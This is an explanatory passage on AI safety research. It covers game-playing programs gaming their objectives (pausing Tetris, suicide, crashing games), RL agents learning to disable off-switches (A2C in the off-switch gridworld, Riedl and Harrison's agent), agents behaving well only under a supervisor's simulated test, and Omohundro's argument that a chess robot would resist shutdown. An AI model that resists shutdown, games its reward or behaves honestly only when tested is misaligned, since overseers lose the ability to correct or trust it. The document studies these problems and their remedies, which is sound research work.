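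Murphy had already seen such counters strongly affect the search during development. "Press no buttons" sometimes took over all the futures because waiting usually raised some value, so he had to limit the weight any one snippet could gain.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list maintained by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, says that the program paused indefinitely "to avoid losing". That phrase describes the last moment of the game well but not the earlier play, since a player trying to avoid losing would have packed the pieces neatly from the start. Neither of Murphy's programs contained a rule about losing, and he noted that even a character's death hardly registered in the learned values until the game reset.

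In Bubble Bobble, playfun paused on its last life, with monsters closing in, for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds of game time. The search kept generating new random futures during the pause until one scored well. Playfun then resumed the game, carried out that sequence and killed three monsters. It never resumed Tetris, presumably because no sequence of button presses could still prevent a loss.

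### Murphy could still end the run

Pausing froze the blocks on the screen, but playfun kept running and adding button presses to its output. Murphy could end the process at any time. He stopped the Bubble Bobble run at the fifth level because the program was pausing so often and he wanted to try other games before the conference deadline.

Playfun could act only by pressing the controller's eight buttons, and it scored every result using the console's 2,048 bytes of memory. Neither the buttons nor the memory included the process running the software or the person in charge of it, so the search could not compare being switched off with other outcomes. Pausing delayed the end of a game, but it was not shutdown resistance, because nobody had told the program to stop.

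Murphy could also have removed Start from the action set once the game was under way. He was reluctant to blacklist a button because he wanted a method that needed no detailed knowledge of any game. He suggested letting playfun skip a turn instead, which would have let it wait without pausing the game.

### Agents that died, stalled or crashed the game

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Several game programs on Krakovna's list did this by changing when or how a game ended.

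In Bubble Bobble, playfun at first wasted its lives, because a dead character soon reappears in the corner of the screen and the search treated dying as a fast way to get there. In Super Mario Bros., it jumped into the first pit of level 1-3. Murphy believed this was the best future available to it, since the objective did not include the number of lives and dying set it back only one screen.

The Road Runner agent described earlier also gained from dying, because it could then repeat part of Level 1. According to Krakovna's list, it killed itself to avoid losing in Level 2, but Saunders and colleagues attribute the habit to the higher score it earned this way. They add that a human player would never get stuck doing this.

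Other programs kept a game going. In the arcade game Qbert, a program that Chrabaszcz and colleagues produced by simulated evolution lured an opponent into following it off a cliff. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, this earned enough points for an extra life, so the program could repeat the trick forever.

A program may also benefit from crashing the game. In *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games*, Salge, Lipski and colleagues (2008) used simulated evolution to produce computer players for strategy games. This method copies successful players with small random changes and deletes unsuccessful ones. They observed that human testers look for a balanced style of play, while a computer player quickly finds exploits. According to Krakovna's list, several players developed ways to crash the game. The procedure was more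 likely to delete a player that had lost, and a game that crashed before the end could not count as a loss.

The list also includes a tic-tac-toe program that made invalid moves far away on the board. Its opponents ran out of memory and crashed, presumably because they tried to store a board that large. The program could only name squares, but a flaw in the software that processed its moves made them harmful, so a program's action set alone doesn't show what effects it can have. Limiting the board to nine squares and checking for illegal moves would have prevented the crashes. Stockfish's crash on an impossible chess position had a similar cause, although a person supplied that position.

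The entry closest to evading an operator involves self-copying programs rather than a game. A researcher wanted to limit how fast the programs multiplied, so after each mutation his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The population evolved to copy slowly under test conditions and quickly elsewhere. When he randomised the test to make it harder to recognise, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed. None of these programs needed any idea of the researcher or of deletion, because deleted programs leave no copies and any mutation that happens to defeat the test will spread.

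### How a learner finds out that a game has stopped

A program that pauses forever or walks in circles ties up a computer, so engineers usually set a time limit. A game can therefore stop either because it has ended under its own rules or because something outside the game has cut it off. A program that learns by reinforcement has to be told which happened, because the difference affects what it learns from its last action.

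The tic-tac-toe learner described earlier moved its estimate for each position towards the estimate for the next one. In a game that gives rewards along the way, the target is r + γV(s′), where r is the reward just received, V(s′) is the estimated value of the situation the learner has reached, and γ is a discount factor, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If the game is over, no rewards can follow, so the target is r alone. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that a learner should use this shorter target only when the ending is part of the task, and should still include V(s′) when a time limit has interrupted a task that could have continued.

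Suppose the program has just earned 1 point, γ is 0.99 and V(s′) is 50. An estimate of 50 corresponds to earning 1 more point at each of the next 69 steps.

| How the software records the stop | Learning target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True ending | r | 1 |
| Cut-off | r + γV(s′) | 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5 |

If the program's estimate for the previous situation was 50.5 and its learning rate is 0.1, the cut-off leaves the estimate unchanged, while the true ending lowers it to 50.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 50.5) = 45.55. The program played equally well and received the same reward in both cases. The careless tic-tac-toe trainer penalised stops by scoring unfinished games as losses, but nobody did that here. The difference comes entirely from the future points that the record leaves out.

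For years, widely used software made this mistake easy. Researchers often connect learning programs to games through a library called Gym, or its successor Gymnasium. After each action, older versions of Gym returned a signal called "done", which showed only whether the game needed restarting. The reason was available in a separate field, but most users treated the two kinds of stop as identical, according to *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* by the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium. In July 2022, the foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a common learning method) and found that only one handled the difference correctly.

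Version 0.26 replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" for a true ending and "truncated" for a cut-off. The developers deliberately chose a change that broke old programs. If old code had continued to run, it would have ignored the new information and its authors would have had no reason to correct it. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the correct target as

target = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(s′)

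Here "terminated" is 1 after a true ending and 0 otherwise, so the last term remains after a cut-off. Code that replaces it with "done" removes the last term after every stop.

A time limit can also be part of the game, like the final whistle in football. The Farama Foundation counts this as a true ending and says the program must then be able to observe how much time remains. A program that knows the time may exploit the ending. Pardo and colleagues describe a small task in which jumping into a trap earns 1 point, but every later step in the trap loses 1. A learner that knows the remaining time can wait until the last step and then jump. They also trained a simulated one-legged robot, which learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. It gained distance this way, and the fall that followed no longer mattered.

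### How the record can make a program avoid being stopped

Pardo and colleagues used a small grid to test how the record of a game's end affects what a program learns. The program could collect 50 points in one corner or 20 in the opposite one, it lost 1 point for each move, and a game stopped after three steps. When the software treated these stops as true endings and did not show the program the time, the program learned to head for whichever corner was closer. When the software treated them as cut-offs, the program learned to head for the 50 points from everywhere, even though the grid, rewards and time limit were the same.

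The difference also mattered in larger tasks. With stops recorded as cut-offs, the one-legged robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, after training in games of only 200 steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of simulated walking, found significant improvements from the same change and noted that researchers often overlook this choice or don't document it.

An operator's stop could have a more troubling effect if the software recorded it wrongly. Suppose a program can earn points equally well in two rooms, but the operator halts half of its steps in the left room and none in the right. With the numbers above, a step in the right room has a target of 50.5. If the software records each halt as a true ending, the average target in the left room is (1 + 50.5) / 2 = 25.75, and the program will learn to stay in the right room. If the software records the halts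 as cut-offs, both rooms have a target of 50.5 and the program has no reason to prefer either.

Pardo and colleagues did not run this experiment, but the example follows from their formula. They say their correction applies to any early stop caused by something outside the task, which would include an operator stopping the program. The correction depends on a reasonably accurate V(s′), because the program has to estimate rewards it never received.

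The wrong record makes a program avoid stops only if the program can influence how often they happen. A stop that is equally likely everywhere lowers the estimates for both rooms by the same amount. But a program may associate stops with a place even when the operator didn't intend such a pattern. Pardo and colleagues point out that if a learner with no clock spends a whole 100-step game on its starting square, one in every hundred steps there will end in a stop, while none will if it always leaves that square at once.

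The same error can make a program seek to be stopped. Suppose that the program loses 1 point at every step, as in many maze tasks, and V(s′) is −50. The target is −1 if a stop is recorded as a true ending and −50.5 if it is recorded as a cut-off. A program trained on the first target will learn to go where the operator is likely to halt it, because halting appears to cancel all later penalties.

Correct records would not have stopped a learning program from pausing Tetris. If the program loses 1 point when the game ends and gets nothing otherwise, an endless pause is worth 0, which is better than −1. A time limit would end the run, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the learning target at the cut-off would still be 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0. To prevent the pausing, an engineer could remove the pause button or subtract points for every paused step. With the same discount factor, a penalty of 0.02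 per step adds up to 2 points over an endless pause, which is worse than losing 1 point when the game ends.

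## Off-switch experiments with agents in small grid games

The game programs described so far could not reach their own off-switch, because no chess move or controller button affects it. To find out what a learning agent does when it can reach the switch, researchers have built small games that contain one. Most are gridworlds, in which an agent moves one square at a time across a board and collects rewards. These games are simple enough for a researcher to work out the best behaviour and compare it with what the agent learns.

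### Interruption as a temporary change of policy

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) begins with a warehouse robot that learns by reinforcement. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so a trip outside earns only about 0.5 on average. If the robot treats the shutdowns as part of its task, it will learn to stay indoors, even though its rewards were set correctly and nobody meant to discourage it from going out.

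Accurate records of why each run stopped removed a similar bias in the two-room example of the previous section. Orseau, of Google DeepMind, and Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed another remedy, for agents that go on running and learning during an interruption. The interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with a different one, the interruption policy, which might stop all movement or step back from a cliff. The agent then takes action a with probability

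θ × I × π_INT(a) + (1 − θ × I) × π(a)

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy. In the simplest case, I is 1 if the operator has pressed the button and 0 otherwise. The number θ is the probability that a press takes effect. If θ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy after nine presses out of ten, on average.

This override is part of the agent's software but not of the policy it learns, so training cannot weaken it directly. Training could still teach the agent to avoid the places where people interrupt it, or to disable the button. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite being interrupted, its own policy approaches the one that would be best for the task if there were no interruptions. In the long run, it acts as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, so it neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

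Such an agent may earn less than one that takes interruptions into account. Orseau and Armstrong show this with a two-state game. In the first state, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and moves it to the second state. There, action a again earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take action b, which earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.5, so a reward counts half as much as the same reward one step earlier.

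| Behaviour | Value, starting in the first state |
|---|---|
| Always a, without interruptions | 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 |
| Always a, with interruptions at least half the time | At most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.75 |
| Always b | 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 |

The figure of 1.75 is too high, because it counts only the first possible interruption and assumes that every later step earns the full 1, but it is still lower than 1.8. A learner that counts interruptions will therefore always choose b and never enter the only state where the operator can interrupt it. A safely interruptible learner will keep choosing a, even though doing so earns less.

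### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. The tic-tac-toe learner kept one estimate for each position, whereas these methods keep an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. Suppose an action has earned reward r and led to state s′. The two methods then correct its estimate as follows:

Q-learning: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, ·)]

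Sarsa: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

As before, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. The rules differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the highest estimate for any action in the new state, whatever the agent does there, while Sarsa uses the estimate for a′, the action the agent takes next.

In the two-state game, suppose both learners have fully learned the task without interruptions. Their estimated values in the second state are 2 for action a and 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 for action b. The operator then starts interrupting half of their visits to that state. The table gives the learning target for choosing a in the first state.

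| Method | No interruption follows | An interruption follows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.75 |

Sarsa's estimate falls to 1.75 or lower. Repeating b is worth 1.8, so Sarsa comes to avoid the second state. Q-learning's estimate stays at 2. Q-learning learns from the forced move only that b is a poor choice in the second state, which was already true.

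Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change. When an interruption forces an action, their variant, Safe-Sarsa, computes the update using a next action a′ drawn from the agent's own policy. The agent still carries out the forced action, but the estimate for the previous step no longer depends on it.

### What the proof assumes

The proof for Q-learning applies to a finite game with bounded rewards in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, even as its share of random actions falls towards zero.

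This last condition restricts the operator too. If interruptions always succeed at a certain spot, the agent never learns what its other actions would do there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep θ below 1 and let it rise slowly. They allow, for example, θ = 1 − c′/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c′ is a constant of at most 1. With c′ = 1 and natural logarithms, θ is about 0.93 after a million steps, so the agent would still ignore about 7 per cent of button presses. An operator who needs every press to work while the agent is learning cannot rely on this proof.

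If engineers don't need to override an agent until training is over, they can train it without interruptions and add the override to the finished policy. Orseau and Armstrong were interested in the harder case of an agent that keeps learning while people use it.

They also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent. They offered this result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. They left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without estimating values, can be made safe in the same way. Their approach also does not suit scheduled interruptions, such as an hour at 2 a.m. every night, because an agent that acts as if no interruption is coming will not prepare for one.

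A practical test can easily fail to meet these conditions, as an informal experiment by Richard Möhn did. He trained learners to balance a pole on a moving cart and ended the run whenever the cart moved more than one unit to the right. The Q-learning cart's average position was −0.16 with interruptions and −0.07 without them. For a variant of Sarsa, the averages were −0.12 and −0.06. Both averages shifted to the left, away from the interruptions, but Möhn wrote that he was left "with more questions than answers". His interruptions ended the run instead of switching the policy, so the result does not contradict the proof.

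### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes the off-switch problem in a set of test games. An agent has to cross a warehouse to reach a goal, which earns 50 points and ends the game. It loses 1 point per step, and the game stops after 100 steps. The route passes through a narrow corridor with an interruption square. In half of the games, the agent gets stuck on this square and keeps losing points until the game ends, as if someone had switched it off to prevent a collision. A button elsewhere on the board disables the interruption, but the agent has to take a detour to reach it.

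Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the route by way of the button takes 14.

| Route | Without an interruption | With an interruption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50 − 10 = 40 | −100 | −30 |
| By way of the button | 50 − 14 = 36 | Cannot happen | 36 |

Pressing the button raises the agent's average score by 66 points. It would still help if interruptions were rare. If they occur with probability p, the direct route earns 40 − 140p points on average, so pressing the button, which earns 36, is better when p exceeds about 3 per cent.

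Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that takes the direct route anyway. They judged agents by a second score, hidden from the agent, that equals the reward in games without an interruption. The direct route scores 40 by that measure and the detour 36. They acknowledge that this measure only approximates safe interruptibility and would fail, for example, if an agent knew beforehand whether it would be interrupted.

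The researchers trained two learning algorithms that use neural networks. Rainbow is an elaborate form of Q-learning, while A2C directly adjusts the probability of each action, using the results of its current policy. They trained each algorithm 20 times, for a million steps each time, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow did not, which is what Orseau and Armstrong's theory had predicted.

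A2C's behaviour is a clear case of shutdown resistance. Like the Road Runner agent that got past the Blocker, A2C learned this by trial and error, without needing to understand what the button was for. It could disable the interruption inside the game only because the researchers had put the switch on the board, and they could still end the training.

### Which action the agent learns from

Rainbow passed the test only after Leike and colleagues changed its code so that it learned from the action the game carried out rather than the one it proposed. The two can differ during an interruption, when an agent may propose to move left, towards the goal, but the game carries out "up" instead, which leaves it in place.

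For example, suppose the agent reaches the interruption square on its fifth step. If it is interrupted, it spends the other 95 steps there. If the software records the proposed action, the agent receives 95 examples in which moving left achieved nothing, compared with a single success from a game without an interruption. Its estimates for moving left and for entering the square both fall, so the button becomes attractive. If the software records the executed action, the 95 examples are of moving up. They are accurate, since moving up from that square never gets the agent anywhere, and the estimate for moving left depends only on the times the agent actually moved left.

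Whether Q-learning is safely interruptible therefore depends on how the software records actions. The proof assumes that the agent knows which action it took, but ordinary software may record a different one. Like confusing terminated games with truncated ones, this mistake does not cause an error message or obviously worse play.

### Algorithms that ignore interruptions also ignore damage

In another game from the same set, ignoring interference looks like a weakness. On its way to a gold coin worth 50 points, the agent can earn 5 points by drinking a flask of whisky. It then acts at random 90 per cent of the time and takes much longer to reach the coin. Ordinary Rainbow drank the whisky because it rated the situation afterwards by what the best policy could still achieve, although the agent could no longer follow that policy. When Leike and colleagues replaced Rainbow's update rule with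 Sarsa's, the agent learned to walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, treated both games as examples of one problem, in which something changes an agent's action between its choice and its execution. That could be a supervisor, a safety filter, a damaged motor or whisky. They compared four algorithms:

- Q-learning.
- Virtual Sarsa, which draws the next action for its update from the agent's own policy, as Safe-Sarsa does during an interruption.
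- Empirical Sarsa, which uses the next action that really happened.
- An evolution strategy, which tries out variations of a whole policy and keeps those that earn the most reward.

They also invented a third game, in which a supervisor checks the agent in a simulation. The agent first chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but 10 per cent of the time the game gives it the other one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. When the agent enters the real task, the supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, and the agent loses 3 points.

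| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Behaviour in the supervised game | Average reward in that game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses the real task and exploits the flaw in both | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | The same | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw in both | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Chooses the real task, is honest in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality | 2.7 |

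The averages in the last column follow from the rules. Q-learning, for example, loses 3 points in 90 per cent of games and earns 1 in the rest, which gives 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. An agent that chose the real task and was always honest would earn 1.8. In all 100 training runs, each algorithm learned the behaviour in the table.

These results corrected an earlier explanation by Leike and colleagues, who had attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is off-policy (able to learn about the best policy while following another) or on-policy (learning the value of the policy it follows). Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, yet it ignores interruptions. The difference depends on which next action the update uses. Virtual Sarsa's result in the off-switch game was less stable than it appears in the table, since individual runs switched back and forth between strategies late in training. Langlois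 and Everitt thought the fixed learning rate was the likely cause.

Langlois and Everitt's results also show that reinforcement learning does not always produce the behaviour that earns the most reward, contrary to a common assumption. In the supervised game, Q-learning kept choosing the real task even though it lost 3 points each time. Langlois and Everitt still consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four algorithms in this game, because these two misbehave openly, which shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

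### Several learning agents at once

An agent can also learn from interruptions of another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Both cars earn rewards for speed and lose a little for driving too close together. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely. When it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he is afraid to brake even though his controls still work.

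Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not solve this. The proof for a single agent assumes a world whose rules stay fixed, but for Bob's car, Adam's car is part of the world, and its behaviour changes with every interruption. The same problem appears in a much simpler game, where two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both earn a point if their choices match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. If the first agent sees only its own choices, it will learn that playing 0 hardly ever earns a point, but not that the other agent's forced move is the reason.

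El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that interruptions do not distort what agents learn if each agent observes the actions of all the others and uses a suitable update rule, such as that of Q-learning. This takes far more computing resources with many agents, because the number of combinations of actions grows quickly. Agents that observe only their own actions need a signal indicating whether any agent was interrupted during a step, so that the software can discard interrupted steps before the agents learn from them.

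Discarding data can also create bias. If the operator interrupts a robot whenever it enters a certain room, and the software deletes every record of the robot arriving there, the room will look impossible to reach from the remaining records. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this by assuming that an interruption depends on the situation before a step and not on how the step turns out. A tic-tac-toe trainer who discards unfinished games could introduce a similar bias if the operator tends to stop games at particular positions.

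Newspapers reported Orseau and Armstrong's work as Google's "big red button", which El Mhamdi and colleagues found misleading. They wrote that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". The difficulty is training an agent that does not learn to avoid the switch.

### Letting the agent carry on in a simulation

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, proposed hiding interruptions from the agent. When the operator presses the button, the robot's sensors and motors disconnect from the agent's software, which receives simulated images and other data instead. The agent continues its task and keeps collecting rewards in the simulation while a person steers the real robot to safety.

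The experiment placed a Q-learning agent in a gridworld, where it earned 10 points for every step on a blue square and lost 1 for every step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around the board and sometimes touched a red button, which interrupted the agent and moved it away from the blue square. The agent could disable the button by walking to it. Each game lasted 1,000 steps, so the total score could not exceed 10,000, and each step off the blue square lowered that limit by 11 points.

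| Condition | Total reward | Steps off the blue square, by the agent's record | Disables the button? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | 3 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | 395 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | 5 | Yes |
| Interruptions during training, with the simulation | 9,967 | 3 | No |
| The same, but with an abrupt return to reality | 9,758 | 22 | No |

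Disabling the button took the agent two steps and saved it several hundred. When interruptions began only after training, the agent never disabled the button, although people pressed it 50 times and the agent's reward fell by almost half. The agent had never benefited from disabling the button, so it walked back each time.

The agent in the third row used Q-learning, which Orseau and Armstrong had proved safely interruptible, and still learned to disable the button. Riedl and Harrison do not explain the discrepancy. A likely reason is that they moved the agent to other squares during interruptions without recording those moves as its own actions, the same mistake Leike and colleagues had to correct in Rainbow.

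The agent loses reward if it suddenly returns from the simulation to reality far from its task, so Riedl and Harrison make a temporary copy of it. The copy, which does not learn, walks the real robot back to a place that earns the highest reward the agent has seen, while the original continues in the simulation. The original then takes over again. In the fourth row, the agent spent 263 steps away from the blue square without registering any of them. Without this gradual return, the agent left the button alone in the original layout, but learned to disable it every time after the researchers moved the button and removed the penalty for other squares.

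The method requires a simulation that the agent cannot distinguish from reality. If the simulated task is harder than the real one, the agent has a reason to avoid interruptions, and if it is easier, a reason to seek them. Such a simulation is trivial to build for a small grid but not for a busy street. Riedl and Harrison add that they can make no guarantees about an agent that can inspect and change its own code.

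### Training agents to be neutral about when they stop

Safe interruptibility and simulation both try to prevent interruptions from affecting what the agent learns. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) instead train agents that can influence how long they run but have no preference about it. These agents should prefer one outcome to another only when both last equally long, and should choose at random between a short run and a long one.

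Thornley and colleagues define preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. An agent that lacks a preference in this sense does not rank all outcomes on a single scale. This matters because Thornley and others had proved that agents with a complete ranking will often have an incentive to cause or prevent their own shutdown.

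In one gridworld, a run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button by moving onto it, which adds four more. The board contains coins worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is the 2-point coin in a short run and the 3-point coin in a long run. An agent trained with an ordinary reward would learn to press the button every time.

Thornley and colleagues group runs into a series and give the following reward for a coin of value c:

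λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible run lengths, and N counts how often the agent has already chosen the current length in this series. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. The number m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of this length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of living longer, because the best coin earns 2/2 = 1 in a short run and 3/3 = 1 in a long one. (This leaves out a small discount for coins collected later.)

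The factor in front makes repeating a length less rewarding than switching. Take λ = 0.9 and suppose the agent chose the short length in its first two runs. In the third, another short run has the exponent 2 − 2/2 = 1, so the best coin is worth 0.9. A long run has the exponent 0 − 2/2 = −1, so the best coin is worth 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The agent would do best to alternate, but it cannot, because every run looks the same to it and it doesn't remember earlier ones. Its best policy is to pick each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward over a series has both properties.

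They score an agent on each property separately. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that it collects, given the length it has chosen. Neutrality measures how random that choice is:

neutrality = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible lengths, and p is the probability of each. An agent that presses the button in half of its runs scores 1, one that presses it in 90 per cent scores 0.47, and one that always or never presses it scores 0.

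Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in nine gridworlds and found that they became useful and neutral. The agents did not need many more runs to learn to collect coins effectively than agents trained with an ordinary reward. They kept a separate set of probabilities for every situation, so this first study did not test whether the behaviour carries over to new boards.

Thornley and colleagues do not object to an agent pressing a shutdown-delay button half the time, because one that always avoided the button might prefer short runs and try to get itself shut down, for example by misbehaving. Their argument that such an agent would still accept being switched off concerns situations outside the grid, where an agent rarely chooses exactly how long it will run and can usually only change the odds. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will switch it off tonight, and it could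 reduce this to 10 per cent by neglecting some of its work. A neutral agent would not neglect its work for this purpose. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, derives a condition of this kind from a lack of preference between runs of different lengths, together with further assumptions. The coin-collecting experiments test only for that lack of preference, since they never require the agent to sacrifice anything to change the odds.

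*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, extended the training to agents with neural networks and to language models. In situations not met in training, agents trained with A2C were 18 per cent more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, and agents trained with PPO, a related method, were 11 per cent more useful. A language model achieved the highest possible usefulness and nearly the highest neutrality. The A2C result is notable because A2C learned to press the off-switch button in 2017. Thornley and colleagues argue that safe interruptibility does not work for algorithms of this type, whereas Leike and colleagues thought a simple modification might sometimes be enough.

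Another abstract of this work, by Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), reports a test closer to the theory, in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 before, 0.30 after | 0.42 before, 0.23 after |
| Share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice | 0.59 before, 0.01 after | 0.53 before, 0.00 after |

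"Before" and "after" refer to models without and with the special training. The training looks more successful in one row than in the other. A trained model that always takes its most likely option would almost never pay, but one that picks options according to their probabilities, as language models commonly do, would still pay about a quarter of the time or more. Under the theory, a neutral agent never pays, so the training moved these models towards neutrality but did not achieve it.

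### How much a small test can show

Leike and colleagues describe their gridworlds as minimal safety checks. They argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in them is also unlikely to behave safely in the real world, where testing is much harder. The argument is persuasive as far as incentives go, since A2C disabled the off-switch because doing so earned more reward, and a larger world would not remove that incentive.

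But the experiments test the whole training setup, not just the algorithm. Rainbow's result depended on which action its software recorded. Riedl and Harrison's agent disabled the button when people interrupted it during training, but accepted 50 interruptions when they began after training. An engineer could therefore use an algorithm that fails the test, provided nobody interrupts the agent until training is over and its policy no longer changes. A failing algorithm may also seem safe in a larger world until the agent discovers the switch, which takes much longer there.

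The claim, taken literally, would also rule out every algorithm that Langlois and Everitt tried, since each one trained agents that either disabled the off-switch or drank the whisky. They point out that a designer can get both games right with Q-learning by recording the executed action in the off-switch game and the proposed action in the whisky game. But the designer has to know in advance which changes to the agent's actions are legitimate supervision and which are damage.

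Leike and colleagues say that a set of tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none. Rainbow's success is somewhat stronger evidence because a theory predicted and explains it. But the theory only says that such an agent has no incentive to go out of its way to disable the switch. The agent has no reason to keep the switch working either. If the button that disables the switch had been on the shortest route to the goal, an agent that ignores interruptions would have walked over it.

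Training can also produce good behavior specifically for the test. In Langlois and Everitt's supervised game, the evolution strategy learned to be honest in the simulation because this gave it access to the larger reward outside. Like the self-copying programs that multiplied slowly only under test conditions, it needed no concept of a supervisor. A supervisor who relied on the simulation alone would have rejected the other three algorithms, which visibly exploited the flaw, and approved the evolution strategy.

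## The argument that a chess robot would resist being switched off

A2C learned by trial and error to disable an off-switch, which earned it more reward. Nine years before that experiment, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that a capable machine could work out the benefit of doing this in advance, even if its only goal was to play chess. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he wrote that unless a chess-playing robot was designed very carefully, it would be dangerous, because it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. In a conference talk that March, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he compared such a robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

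The robot illustrates an idea called instrumental convergence. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The idea is that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and gathering resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls self-preservation perhaps the most obvious of these, because an agent that has stopped operating cannot, for example, fetch coffee.

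### The argument in five premises

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to a single sentence, which he said his nine-year-old nephew could explain to his friends. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. The robot's goal is to play good chess.
2. Once switched off, it plays no chess.
3. The robot knows this.
4. The robot can affect whether someone switches it off.
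5. The robot chooses whatever best serves its goal.

The robot will therefore try to prevent a shutdown whenever doing so would let it play more chess overall. Suppose it expects to play another 1,000 games if it stays on, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its owner will unplug it tonight. Guarding the plug would remove this risk but take as long as playing ten games.

| Choice | Expected games |
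|---|---|
| Leave the plug alone | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 |
| Guard the plug | 1,000 − 10 = 990 |

The robot guards the plug because it compares two futures, and the one in which it guards the plug has a value of 990, while the other has a value of 500. It can make this comparison without fearing death.

Omohundro supported the last premise with an argument from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using time and energy without getting anywhere better by its own standards. Omohundro expected a machine that could improve itself to find and remove such inconsistencies, and so end up choosing like a rational economic agent, whatever its original design.

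The phrase "best serves its goal" still needs a definition. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, says that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known version of the argument requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The example above uses the expected number of games, a natural choice but not the only one.

By the same reasoning, the robot would try to get more computers, to play better chess, and copy itself, to play more games. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), it would also resist being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It might accept such a change if the alternative were being shut down. However, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are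 right, the robot need not resist learning checkers, but it still has a reason to resist being switched off.

Omohundro acknowledged exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but did not think they mattered for most real systems.

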